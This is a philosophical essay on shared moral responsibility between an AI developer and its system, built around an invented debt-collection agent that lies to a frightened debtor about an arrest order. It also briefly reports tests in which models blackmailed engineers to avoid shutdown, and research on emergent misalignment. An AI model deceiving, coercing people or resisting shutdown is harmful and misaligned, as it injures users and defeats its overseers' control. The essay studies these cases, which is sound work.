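# Can a Developer and an AI System Share Responsibility for Harm That Comes from Trained Values?

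## The question, an example, and the basic concepts

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and an act or outcome that can make praise, blame or a demand for an answer fitting. Most philosophical work on it concerns one person and one deed. A case is harder when one agent gives another a motive and the second agent harms someone by acting on it. Philosophers have long argued about brainwashers and hypnotists who do this to people, and the same problem now arises with companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A developer is the organisation that trains an AI system and decides what values it should have. Trained values are the stable preferences and priorities that training gives the system and that guide what it does. If the system does harm by acting on those values, can the developer and the system both be fully responsible?

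An agent is fully responsible for an outcome when no lack of control, knowledge or causal contribution reduces its responsibility, and solely responsible when no other agent is responsible for that outcome. Someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, as the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt noted when discussing a willing drug addict and the person who deliberately made him addicted.

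### A constructed example

In an invented case, a company builds and runs an AI agent (a language model that can carry out a task over many steps) to collect debts. The agent cares above all about recovering money. In a text chat, it sees that a debtor is frightened and confused. It considers this, concludes that a threat would probably work, and falsely tells the debtor that a court has ordered their arrest unless they pay that day. The debtor pays $40,000 that they did not owe.

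The case comes in three variants, which differ in how the agent came by its priority.

- In variant A the developer wanted this conduct. It picked out chats in which scared people paid up and trained the agent to produce more of them.
- In variant B the developer wanted money and gave little thought to method. It rewarded high recovery rates and skipped the tests that would have shown the danger.
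- In variant C the developer meant to build a fair collector. It also trained the same model on an unrelated task, and the overriding concern with money arose, unexpectedly, from that.

The chat is word for word the same in all three. "Cares", "sees" and "weighs" describe what the system does with information. It processes information about the debtor's fear, and this changes what it writes. Philosophers disagree about whether a responsible agent needs more than this, and the example leaves that question open.

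### How training shapes values

No engineer writes code telling the agent to threaten confused people. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing, and so becomes able to imitate many kinds of speaker, honest and dishonest. The developer then trains it further by giving it examples of good answers to copy, rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that an automatic system scores highly, or using written principles. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that Fortune (2026) describes, the model uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training, so the process does not rely on human feedback alone. Anthropic has also proposed a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning (the later training on chosen examples) in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the principles and the reasons for them. OpenAI's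 counterpart is its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as a formal framework for how its models should behave.

All of this alters the system's dispositions, meaning how it tends to respond across a huge range of situations, most of which nobody has examined, rather than dictating single acts. Suppose the developer trains its agent on a thousand chats in which courteous collectors get paid. The chats fit both "be courteous" and "get paid", and only a case where courtesy loses money will show which lesson the model has learned. Real developers run into this problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. Anthropic found that training on prompts very like those tests cut the blackmail rate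 considerably but did not improve the model's results on a separate alignment assessment.

Training a model to follow a narrow rule can also affect its behaviour more broadly than intended. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person asking. Such a model might generalise the rule into a trait of caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Publishing principles also does not ensure that models follow them. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

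So in all three variants, nobody at the company wrote the threat or knew that this debtor existed. But the company still had a great deal of influence over the model. Anthropic writes that it has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that once it has decided to create the model, "even inaction is a kind of action".

### What "responsible" can mean

People may name different parties as responsible for the lost $40,000 without disagreeing, because "responsible" has several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish several senses of the sentence "actor A is responsible for occurrence O": causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. For the debt-collection case, it also helps to distinguish blameworthiness from moral responsibility.

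Causal responsibility is just being a cause. Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The agent's priority on money, the invented court order, the debtor's fear and a working bank account together suffice for the loss. Without the training that produced the priority, the remaining conditions would not suffice, so the training is a cause. The threat and the debtor's fear are causes by the same test. The test does not rank causes, and it applies to things as well as people. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a faulty gasket is responsible for a car's breaking down. Showing that the developer "caused" the harm is therefore easy in all three variants but settles little.

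Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. The agent's task is to collect debts, and the developer's duties include testing what it releases. Duties set out in advance what someone ought to do, and they matter afterwards because blaming someone usually requires showing that they failed to meet a duty. Porter and colleagues add that a role can itself be badly designed, as when an engineer's obligation to deliver on time conflicts with the duty to make the product safe. If variant B's engineers skipped the tests because management had set a release date that left no time for testing, much of the fault lies with management.

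If an agent is morally responsible for something, it is fitting to ask for its reasons and to praise or blame it depending on the answer. An agent is blameworthy, meaning that it deserves blame, if it is responsible and did wrong without excuse or justification. A human debt collector who lies to a debtor to stop her from wiring her savings to a swindler is responsible for the lie, but he has a justification. A collector who repeats a threat from a skilfully forged court order has an excuse, since he had no reason to doubt the order. A four-year-old who reads the same threat aloud from a card is exempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the contrast between excuses and exemptions to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". We can still demand proper regard from someone with an excuse, but we can't reasonably demand it from someone with an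 exemption, at least for now.

Much of the argument over AI systems is about whether they are exempt from responsibility. Porter and colleagues exempt all AI systems on the ground that they cannot choose not to act as they do, but the authors treat this as a starting assumption of their framework and give it little defence.

Liability is being open to a burden such as punishment or paying compensation, whether or not one is blameworthy. An employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In negligence law, by contrast, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty was meant to prevent. Someone can also be blameworthy without owing compensation. If the debtor had dismissed the threat, the lie would have been just as nasty, but there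 would have been no $40,000 to give back.

### The knowledge condition

What makes an agent morally responsible, as opposed to merely a cause? The usual answer names two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes as each necessary and together sufficient. The agent must have had enough control over the act, and must have been suitably aware of what it was doing. (Some philosophers count the second as part of the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* point out. Keeping them separate is more useful for the debt-collection case, because the developer's knowledge varies so much between the variants.)

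In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button on a gym wall that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. Philosophers have proposed four things that John must have been aware of to be blameworthy: what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow from it, and that he had an alternative. All four have critics. For consequences, most writers require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, but they differ over whether John must have had a broken arm in mind or only somebody getting hurt. The looser standard matters a lot for developers, who could hardly foresee the particular debtor and threat but might well foresee that a debt collector built to maximise recovery would bully someone.

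Now suppose John thought the button was a light switch because he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread. He caused his own ignorance. Holly Smith (1983) called this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant of the wrongness of what he does next. Skipping the tests in variant B closely fits this description. The developer controlled whether to run them, and it did not know because it failed to run them.

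Michael Zimmerman and others argue, however, that blame for a benighting act has the same requirements as blame for any other act, so the person must have been aware at the time that the act was wrong. A developer that skipped the tests while thinking "we really should run these" would then be blameworthy, while one to which the thought never occurred would have an excuse, unless an earlier, knowing wrong explains why it didn't. Applied consistently, this argument would excuse much ordinary carelessness. Many philosophers reject it for that reason, and hold that a person can meet the knowledge condition through beliefs they aren't thinking about at the time, or merely by having been able to know better. If they are right, ignorance does not excuse the developer in variant B.

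Variant C is less clear, because what an agent can reasonably foresee depends on what its field has already learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) discusses a programmer who released an experimental computer worm that copied itself much faster than he had expected. It is debatable whether he was negligent, because worms were almost unknown then, but a programmer who did the same today would not have that excuse.

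Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to variant C in current research. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, define it as broad, though uneven, misalignment that follows from narrow fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that it is largely predictable, though researchers have often treated it as a surprise. The closer a test question lay to the centre of the harmful training data, in the original model's representations, the worse the retrained model behaved on it. The average rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73 across 12 pairings of model and dataset. Since the measure uses only the model from before the harmful training, a developer could in principle run this check in advance. But the developer would have to suspect its data and think to check debt-collection chats in particular, and if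 those chats lay far from the data, the check would predict little bad behaviour in them. Some philosophers would therefore call variant C a responsibility gap, Andreas Matthias's (2004) term for harm done by an AI system for which, they argue, we can fairly hold no one responsible.

### Control and responsiveness to reasons

Control raises the problem of free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the view that free will is compatible with determinism. Philosophers often state it as a view about moral responsibility instead. Incompatibilism is the view that if determinism is true, nobody has free will or, in the version about responsibility, nobody is morally responsible. A compatibilist cannot conclude that the debt-collection agent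 lacks control merely because earlier causes fixed its values, since earlier causes may have fixed people's values too. The compatibilist has to explain which kinds of causes leave an agent in control.

The most influential answer comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which starts from a thought experiment by Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to do something and stands ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones wavers. Jones does it on his own without wavering, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on the process that actually produced the act, not on whether the agent had alternatives. That process must be the agent's own and must be reasons-responsive, meaning that it enables the agent to recognise reasons for and against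 the act and could have led to a different act because of them.

Fischer and Ravizza require the process to have an intermediate degree of responsiveness to reasons. If it had to respond to every sufficient reason, wrongdoers would not be responsible, because they ignore good reasons. Responding to just one reason is too little. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* repeats Fischer and Ravizza's example of someone who would refuse a basketball ticket at $1,000 but buy it at $2,000. This person responds to a reason, but not in a pattern that anyone could make sense of. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the agent to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral ones. Their requirement for acting on reasons is weaker. The process need only be one that would act on one sufficient reason to do otherwise,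 because they hold that such a process can act on any. Several critics find this requirement too weak.

We can apply this to the debt-collection agent by changing the facts of the chat one at a time. Suppose the agent would drop the threat if a supervisor were reading along or if the debtor produced a receipt, but would press on if the debtor mentioned a weak heart. It then responds to reasons in an intelligible pattern, but all the reasons it responds to are about getting the money and not getting caught. The agent did weigh the debtor's fear, but as a sign that the threat would work. A human swindler uses fear in the same way, and we blame him because we suppose that he could have recognised it as a reason to stop. If the agent can recognise it too, then on Fischer and Ravizza's lenient view of acting on reasons, its readiness to stop for a supervisor shows that it could have stopped for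 the debtor. If the agent would not treat the debtor's distress as a reason against the threat, no matter how that distress changed, it fails their test even if its tactics are clever.

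## Being fully responsible without being solely responsible

Suppose the debt-collection agent can recognise the debtor's fear as a reason to stop, and so passes Fischer and Ravizza's test. The developer's lawyers might welcome this, because the agent could then take some of the responsibility off their client. That only works if one agent's responsibility for a harm reduces another's.

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, suggested in a footnote that two people can each be fully responsible for the same act. The essay describes a willing addict who cannot physically resist his craving but is delighted to have it and would try to revive it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would make him take the drug whether or not he wanted it to. But he also takes the drug because he wants the craving to move him, so Frankfurt holds that he may be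 morally responsible for taking it. The footnote supposes that another person deliberately made him an addict. Both may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, Frankfurt writes, "while neither of them is solely responsible for it".

Frankfurt illustrates the difference between full and sole responsibility with a light that either of two switches can turn on. Two people, unaware of each other, each flick one switch at the same moment. Frankfurt holds each of them fully responsible for the light going on, not half responsible, though neither is solely responsible.

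The two people at the light switches act side by side, and either flick would have been enough, whereas the person who creates the addict acts through him. So the light example shows that "fully" and "solely" mean different things, but it leaves open whether someone who supplies a motive and someone who acts on it can both be fully responsible. (Frankfurt claims only that this "may be" so for the addict.) A reader who thinks that the two people at the switches obviously bear half the responsibility each would also need an argument, which the example doesn't provide.

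### The pie fallacy

In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), Michael Zimmerman argued that a person's responsibility never shrinks as more people join in. He was answering Elazar Weinryb, who had written that our idea of responsibility requires us to ascribe it to only one agent. Zimmerman thought this plainly mistaken, but gave more attention to a milder idea, which the word "sharing" tends to suggest, that there is "just so much responsibility to go around" and those involved must divide it.

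Alex Kaiserman, in *Responsibility and the "Pie Fallacy"* (2021), gave the name "pie fallacy" to the fixed-quantity assumption, the mistaken belief that each outcome carries a set amount of responsibility to be divided. Kaiserman finds it in talk of "apportioning" responsibility or "shifting" it onto someone else, and in calling one side "wholly responsible" for a war to clear the other. It also underlies a therapeutic exercise in which a patient troubled by guilt draws a pie chart, gives a slice to everyone responsible for the event, and finds that their own slice is smaller than they had feared.

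Part of Weinryb's claim may still hold if we restrict it to actions. Blomberg and Hindriks, in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, consider two grounds for holding that an action can have only one agent: that all our actions are ultimately movements of our own bodies, and that only an agent can perform an action as a whole. They are not persuaded, but even if an action can have only one agent, that does not help the developer much. Although only the agent wrote the threat, the $40,000 loss is an outcome, and several agents can bring about one outcome.

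They don't need a common plan either. Blomberg and Hindriks describe a case in which two robbers have separately been watching the same bank. One wants the money behind the counter and the other wants the customers' jewellery. Each has overheard the other's plan and sees that he can succeed only if the other acts at the same time. They go in together without ever having spoken, and each is responsible for both robberies because he knows that his own makes the other's possible. By the same reasoning, a developer that never wanted threats could still be responsible for what a threat brought about, if it had some understanding of what its work made possible. The developer in variant A clearly had that understanding, but the one in variant C may not have.

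The main argument against treating blame as a pie compares two cases. In the first, you and several others intentionally bring about something bad. In the second, machines replace the others and make the same causal contributions, while your own intention and contribution stay the same. Blomberg and Hindriks, who borrow the method from Zimmerman and others, see no reason why you would be more or less blameworthy in the second case. If blame came in a fixed amount, you would have to take on the others' shares.

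We can apply the same substitution to the debt-collection agent by comparing two systems that send identical messages for identical causes. One meets every condition of moral responsibility, and the other is an unthinking mechanism. The developer trained both in the same way, knowing the same things. If the substitution argument is sound, the developer is equally responsible for the debtor's loss in both cases. Proving that the system is a responsible agent would therefore not reduce the developer's responsibility, and the developer's critics could accept that it is one without weakening their case.

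### What fixes an agent's degree of responsibility

Kaiserman calls the principle behind this Individualism. According to this principle, facts about an agent, an outcome and the relations between them fully account for the agent's degree of responsibility for that outcome, regardless of how responsible anyone else is.

Individualism allows that other people may cause the facts that determine whether someone is responsible. Suppose someone slips you a drug that makes you uncontrollably violent, and you injure a bystander. The poisoner is responsible for the injury, and you are not. On Kaiserman's account, this is only because you had no control, not because responsibility moved from you to the poisoner. You would be just as free of responsibility if a bad mushroom had had the same effect. Likewise, if a developer's training left its system unable to respond to moral reasons, that inability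 would free the system of responsibility, and the developer's guilt would be a separate matter.

Kaiserman thinks that an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome depends on three dimensions. The causal dimension is how much the agent's act contributed to the outcome. The agential dimension is how strongly the act connects to the agent, and the epistemic dimension is how well the agent foresaw the outcome or could have foreseen it. These last two are the control and knowledge conditions, except that Kaiserman lets them vary by degree. An agent is fully responsible when it falls short on none of the three. The causal dimension is the most disputed, since many philosophers, including Zimmerman, deny that causal contribution comes in degrees.

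### Three shootings

Kaiserman tests the principle on three cases borrowed from the philosopher Sara Bernstein. In One Assassin, A shoots V, and the bullet kills him. In Two Assassins, A and B both shoot V at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. In Two Assassins (Hardy Victim), A and B again shoot together, but V is unusually tough, which neither assassin knows, and it takes both bullets to kill him. A has the same control and the same beliefs in all three cases, so any difference in A's responsibility has to come from the causal dimension.

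Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that in Two Assassins, A and B are each as responsible for V's death as if he had acted alone. A's bullet was enough to kill V, just as it was in One Assassin, and B's bullet doesn't weaken the connection between A's bullet and the death. The same is true of B. Both are therefore fully responsible, or in Kaiserman's phrase, they each "have their own pie". If there were a fixed amount of responsibility to divide between them, each could be as responsible as a lone assassin only if a lone assassin were half responsible.

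This verdict assumes that each bullet is a cause in its own right. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer argues that when two rocks hit a window together and it shatters, each throw is a cause of the shattering. On the opposing view, only the pair of throws is a cause. Neither assassin's shot would then have caused the death by itself, and Two Assassins starts to look like Hardy Victim.

Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about Hardy Victim. Zimmerman thinks A is still as responsible as in One Assassin. He argues that any shot kills only if other conditions hold. The laws of physics must hold, nothing must block the bullet, and V must not be wearing a bulletproof vest. Hardy Victim adds one more condition, B's shot, and Zimmerman sees no reason why it should matter that this condition is somebody's action.

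Kaiserman replies that the list mixes causes with background conditions. When we ask who is responsible for a death, we take the laws of physics and the clear line of fire as given and ask what caused the death. In One Assassin, the cause is A's shot, while in Hardy Victim it is A's and B's shots together. Because A's shot in Hardy Victim contributed to V's death but was not enough to kill him, A is less responsible than a lone assassin would be. The more B's shot contributed, the less responsible A is.

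That last clause suggests a fixed total divided like a pie, which is right up to a point. Kaiserman measures causal contribution using probabilities. In a worked example corrected by Kaiserman's *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017), two causes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing each probability by their sum gives contributions of about 0.82 and 0.18, which add up to 1. Within a single joint causing, then, a larger contribution from one cause means a smaller contribution from the other.

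But these are portions of causal contribution, and a portion can belong to something that bears no responsibility. Suppose that B is replaced by a loaded gun on a shelf, which happens to go off in V's direction just as A fires. Kaiserman holds that A's responsibility falls by as much as it did when B pulled the trigger. A is then partly responsible, and nobody else is responsible. The total responsibility is lower than before, which would be impossible if each death came with a fixed amount.

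Kaiserman holds that A is less responsible in Hardy Victim, but many readers will feel that A is just as bad there as in the other two cases. Kaiserman can accept much of this, because A may well deserve as much blame as a lone assassin while being less responsible for the death. A tried to kill V with a shot he thought would be enough, and he had no control over how tough V was.

The line between causes and background conditions is harder to defend. Kaiserman says we tend to hold fixed whatever is normal. Suppose V is a guard who always wears a vest, but a thief stole it that morning. The missing vest is now abnormal and so looks like a cause of the death. That would make A less responsible for killing V because of a theft A knew nothing about, which is hard to believe. Zimmerman's view avoids this result but has the odd consequence that if a thousand people each knowingly add a drop of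 poison to a cup, and it takes all thousand drops to kill, each of them is as responsible for the death as someone who poured in the whole dose alone.

The dispute continues. *Graded causation and moral responsibility* (Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, 2024) defends the principle that, other things being equal, agents are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much their acts caused it. Bernstein had argued that this principle creates confusion about moral responsibility. If it is true, two agents whose acts are enough to cause a harm only together can both be responsible for it, but neither can be fully responsible. The developer and its system might be in that position, since the loss required both the training and the threat.

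### Measuring responsibility by counting changes

Two computer scientists reached nearly the opposite verdicts in 2004. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it, or would depend on it if some other things had been different. They then count the differences. If A is a cause of an outcome, A's degree of responsibility is

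1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes needed to reach a situation in which the outcome would not have happened without A. If A is not a cause, the degree is 0.

For example, when a motion passes 5–4, any one of its five supporters could have defeated it by switching sides, so N is 0 and each supporter scores 1. When it passes 9–0, four supporters would have to switch, making the vote 5–4, before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive. N is therefore 4, and each supporter scores 1/5.

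On this measure, the assassin in One Assassin scores 1. In Two Assassins, the death depends on A's shot only if we remove B's, so N is 1 and each assassin scores 1/2. In Hardy Victim, the death already depends on each shot, so each assassin scores 1.

| Case | Zimmerman on A | Kaiserman on A | A's score on the 1/(N + 1) measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Assassin | Fully responsible | Fully responsible | 1 |
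| Two Assassins | Fully responsible | Fully responsible | 1/2 |
| Two Assassins (Hardy Victim) | Fully responsible | Less than fully responsible | 1 |

Kaiserman objects that the measure rests on the pie fallacy. Its appeal comes mostly from votes, where every cause is a responsible person's act and it seems natural to call responsibility more "diffuse" in a landslide. But Chockler and Halpern themselves notice that responsibility can also seem more diffuse in a 100–99 vote than in a 1–0 vote, although their measure gives every winning voter a score of 1 in both. Each winning vote is equally decisive in the two elections, but more people are responsible in the larger one. Kaiserman concludes that the number of responsible people explains the intuition in the landslide case too.

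This is a plausible diagnosis of the intuition but a weaker objection to the formula, because the scores do not divide up a fixed total. The five winners' scores in the 5–4 vote add up to 5, while the nine winners' scores in the 9–0 vote add up to 1.8. The assassins' scores add up to 1 in Two Assassins but to 2 in Hardy Victim.

The formula also works the same way whether or not the other causes are agents. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers a forest fire with two possible causes, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If either is enough to burn the forest and both happen, each scores 1/2. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, each scores 1. The arsonist scores lower in the first case because the lightning made the match unnecessary, not because the lightning took on some of the responsibility.

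The best defence of the measure, then, is that it captures criticality rather than moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for moral questions. Criticality is useful to an engineer checking a system for weak points, because the system cannot work without any component that scores 1. If three redundant components each score 1/3, the system can survive the loss of any two.

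As a measure of moral responsibility, though, it gives results that are very hard to accept. If ten assassins fire at once and any one bullet would kill, each scores 1/10. A lone assassin could cut his score from 1 to 1/10 by persuading nine colleagues to fire with him. A backup can also lower the score. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have done so. In one version of the model, Suzy scores only 1/2, even though she alone broke the bottle. The developer of the debt-collection agent could likewise lower its score by showing that a competitor's equally ruthless agent was about to threaten the same debtor.

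Halpern calls the definition "admittedly" naive and considers several repairs. One would make the score fall faster as N rises, to 1/2 after one change, 1/4 after two and so on. Another would weight the causes, so that someone who controls a large block of votes can score higher than someone who controls a few. Neither would give the lone assassin's victim a better answer, because both still lower an agent's score when others make its act redundant.

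According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan build on it in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* to explain how people judge cases with several contributors. This does not answer Kaiserman, who thinks the pie fallacy is common in ordinary judgement, because a formula that matched those judgements well might be reproducing the mistake.

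A second definition of Chockler and Halpern's is more useful for the developer, because it brings in knowledge. They define an agent's "degree of blame" as the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect to have, given what it believes before acting. If there are n situations that the agent thinks possible, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and its act would have degrees of responsibility d₁ to dₙ in them, the degree of blame is

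p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ.

In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. Nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. (This is narrower than blameworthiness, since it ignores whether anyone had a justification for shooting.)

In variant B, the developer skipped its tests. Suppose it put the chance of its agent extorting money by threats at 5 per cent, and that any such extortion would have depended on the training, so the developer would score 1 if it happened. Its degree of blame is then 0.05. If the tests would have raised its estimate to 80 per cent, its degree of blame relative to what it should have believed is 0.8. Halpern leaves open which beliefs to use, but suggests that actual beliefs matter more for judging intent, while the beliefs a party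 should have had may matter more for liability. Neither calculation requires knowing whether the debt-collection agent was itself to blame.

### Compensation has to add up

The most persuasive argument that responsibility comes in a fixed amount is about money. The debtor lost $40,000. If the developer and the system are each fully responsible for that loss, it seems that each owes $40,000, which would leave the debtor $40,000 ahead. To prevent this, we have to divide the bill, and the obvious way is by responsibility, with perhaps 70 per cent for one and 30 per cent for the other. Since the percentages must add up to 100, responsibility itself seems to be a fixed amount.

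However, the fixed amount here is the loss. Compensation is supposed to restore what the debtor lost, which was $40,000. If the debtor's bank refunded the whole sum the next morning, nobody would owe the debtor anything more, though the bank might want its money back. The developer and the system would still be as responsible as before.

The percentages also show only how the parties' responsibility compares, not how responsible each one is. If a court divides damages in proportion to responsibility, two people who are both fully responsible for a loss will each pay half. Two people who are both only slightly responsible will also each pay half if the damages have to be paid in full.

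The law does not always divide liability neatly either. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy break Ned's $100 bottle with simultaneous throws, and that Billy has no money. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy, but no more than $100 in total. They also note a standard principle of American tort law that another wrongdoer's part in causing the same injury does not reduce a defendant's responsibility, and they acknowledge that their own measure of responsibility fits badly with it.

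Other consequences of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. If Suzy apologises to Ned, Billy still owes him an apology. Nobody thinks that two murderers should each serve half a sentence because there was only one victim. Compensation differs because its purpose limits the total, and that limit is a feature of liability.

Responsibility may still affect who pays. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, finds it at least initially plausible that an agent must compensate victims for an outcome of its choice only if it is responsible for that outcome. This condition would not settle how much the agent owes. Lawyers and economists have proposed various rules for setting the amount. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* applies one from cooperative game theory, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants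 could join. The resulting shares always add up to the whole, which a court needs when dividing a loss.

Requiring shares of responsibility to add up to a fixed whole may not be desirable. Chockler and Halpern mention work on a new definition, based on the Shapley value, that is meant to distinguish the 100–99 vote from the 1–0 vote. If the new definition had this requirement, it would make the assumption that their original formula avoids.

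### From side by side to one after the other

The assassin cases refute the claim that a developer and its system cannot both be fully responsible, if the only ground for that claim is that there is not enough responsibility for both. But nothing so far shows that they can both be fully responsible. A and B shoot independently, and neither gives the other a reason to shoot or made the other into someone who would.

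The developer and its system form a causal chain in which the training produced the priority on money, the priority led to the threat, and the threat led to the loss. This differs from Hardy Victim, even though the loss took both the training and the threat, because B's bullet reaches V without any help from A, whereas the system's threat is itself partly a result of what the developer did. Kaiserman thinks that two agents can both be fully responsible when one causes the other to cause the harm, and Individualism allows this. Whether the developer is fully responsible depends on how much its training contributed to the loss, and on whether the system's own decision to threaten the debtor changes that.

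## What the developer is responsible for when the system acts

The developer's lawyers can also argue that the agent itself decided to threaten the debtor. The company trained the agent, but nobody at the company made that decision, and they can say that one party is not responsible for what another decides to do. This argument does not assume that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide.

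Criminal courts sometimes accept arguments of this kind. In *Causation in the Law*, H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that an intervening agent, someone whose act comes between another person's act and the harm, normally relieves that person of criminal responsibility if the intervention is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two are not acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2021) describes how the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed this formula in the case of a drug user who injected himself and died. The court held that the man who supplied the drug had not caused the death, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision.

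Honoré gives a simpler example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005), in which someone wrongfully blocks a footpath and a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path caused the injury. If a passer-by throws the walker in, we would naturally attribute the injury to the passer-by. Honoré thinks limits like this protect our sense of who we are, because without them a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible. But a teacher can deserve credit for teaching well without the result becoming any less the student's. The example gives us a reason to distinguish what each person did, but not to ignore everyone except the last person in the chain.

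Courts do not apply the formula consistently either. When a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots at him but kills the hostage, the officer's act can be deliberate, and careless enough for the hostage's family to win damages. Du Bois-Pedain points out that criminal courts still treat the gunman as having caused the death. In such cases the law can hold both people responsible, even though one acted after the other.

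The lawyers' argument also works only if the debt-collection agent is capable of a free, deliberate and informed act. If it is only a mechanism, its threat doesn't break the causal chain, just as the flight of a bullet doesn't. So the lawyers must first show that their client has built a responsible agent.

### The bomb cases

In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), Zimmerman denied that intervening agents are special. He wrote that when a second wrongdoer joins in, responsibility "may be multiplied". Yet an intervening agent often seems to make a difference, and Kaiserman uses three cases to find out why.

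In Bomb, A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse, and the explosion kills V. In Bomb (Intervening Agent), the fuse fizzles out, but B, another enemy of V's, happens to walk past, sees the bomb and relights it. A seems much less responsible for this death than for the one in Bomb. In Bomb (Lightning), the fuse again fizzles out, but a bolt of lightning relights it. A seems less responsible here too, even though lightning cannot be responsible for anything. So B's responsibility cannot be what lowers A's.

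Zimmerman suggested, tentatively, that other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control. Kaiserman replies that A lit the fuse expecting V to die, and V died. A could not have foreseen how V would die, but that kind of ignorance rarely reduces responsibility. Someone who shoots and kills a person is no less responsible for the death if the gun, unknown to the shooter, works by electricity instead of gunpowder.

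Kaiserman instead places the difference in the causal dimension. Lighting the fuse was enough, in the circumstances, to kill V when the fuse burned down properly, but not when it fizzled out. In that case, A's act only contributed to a death that also required B's match or the lightning. This depends heavily on what counts as "the circumstances", since B's walking past intending murder was a circumstance too. As with the assassins, Kaiserman holds fixed what is normal, which can mean typical, working as designed or permitted. For example, if a passenger jumps in terror from a recklessly driven car and breaks a leg, we hold the driver fully responsible because jumping was reasonable.

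Kaiserman thinks that what is normal determines which claim we are making when we say "A caused the death", much as a speaker's location determines what "It's raining here" means. On this view, the facts about causes, which make that claim true or false, don't depend on what is normal.

### Supplying a motive and leaving an opportunity

B already wanted V dead when he came to the bomb, and A gave him only an opportunity. The equivalent in debt collection would be a thief who breaks into the agent's controls and orders it to demand money for him. The developer may have been careless about security, but it did not give the thief his intention to steal. In the original case, by contrast, the developer's training produced the priority that the agent acted on.

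On Kaiserman's account, we should ask whether the training was enough to bring about the threat under normal conditions. Frightened and confused debtors are typical in debt collection, and in variants A and B the agent is working as designed when it puts money first. Nothing abnormal had to happen after the training for a debtor to receive a threat, so the training looks like a full cause of the loss. The developer could object that threats are not permitted, so the agent's threat was as abnormal as B's match. But the same reasoning would help someone who raises a child to pick pockets, since theft is not permitted either.

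In variant C, the threat was neither typical nor designed. The model generalised oddly from an unrelated task, but it already had that tendency when the developer trained it. Lawyers distinguish hidden conditions like this from later interventions. Honoré notes that when a victim has an unusually thin skull, we still attribute the injury to whoever struck the blow. The developer's causal contribution may therefore be as large in variant C as in variant A. If so, any excuse has to rest on what the developer could have known.

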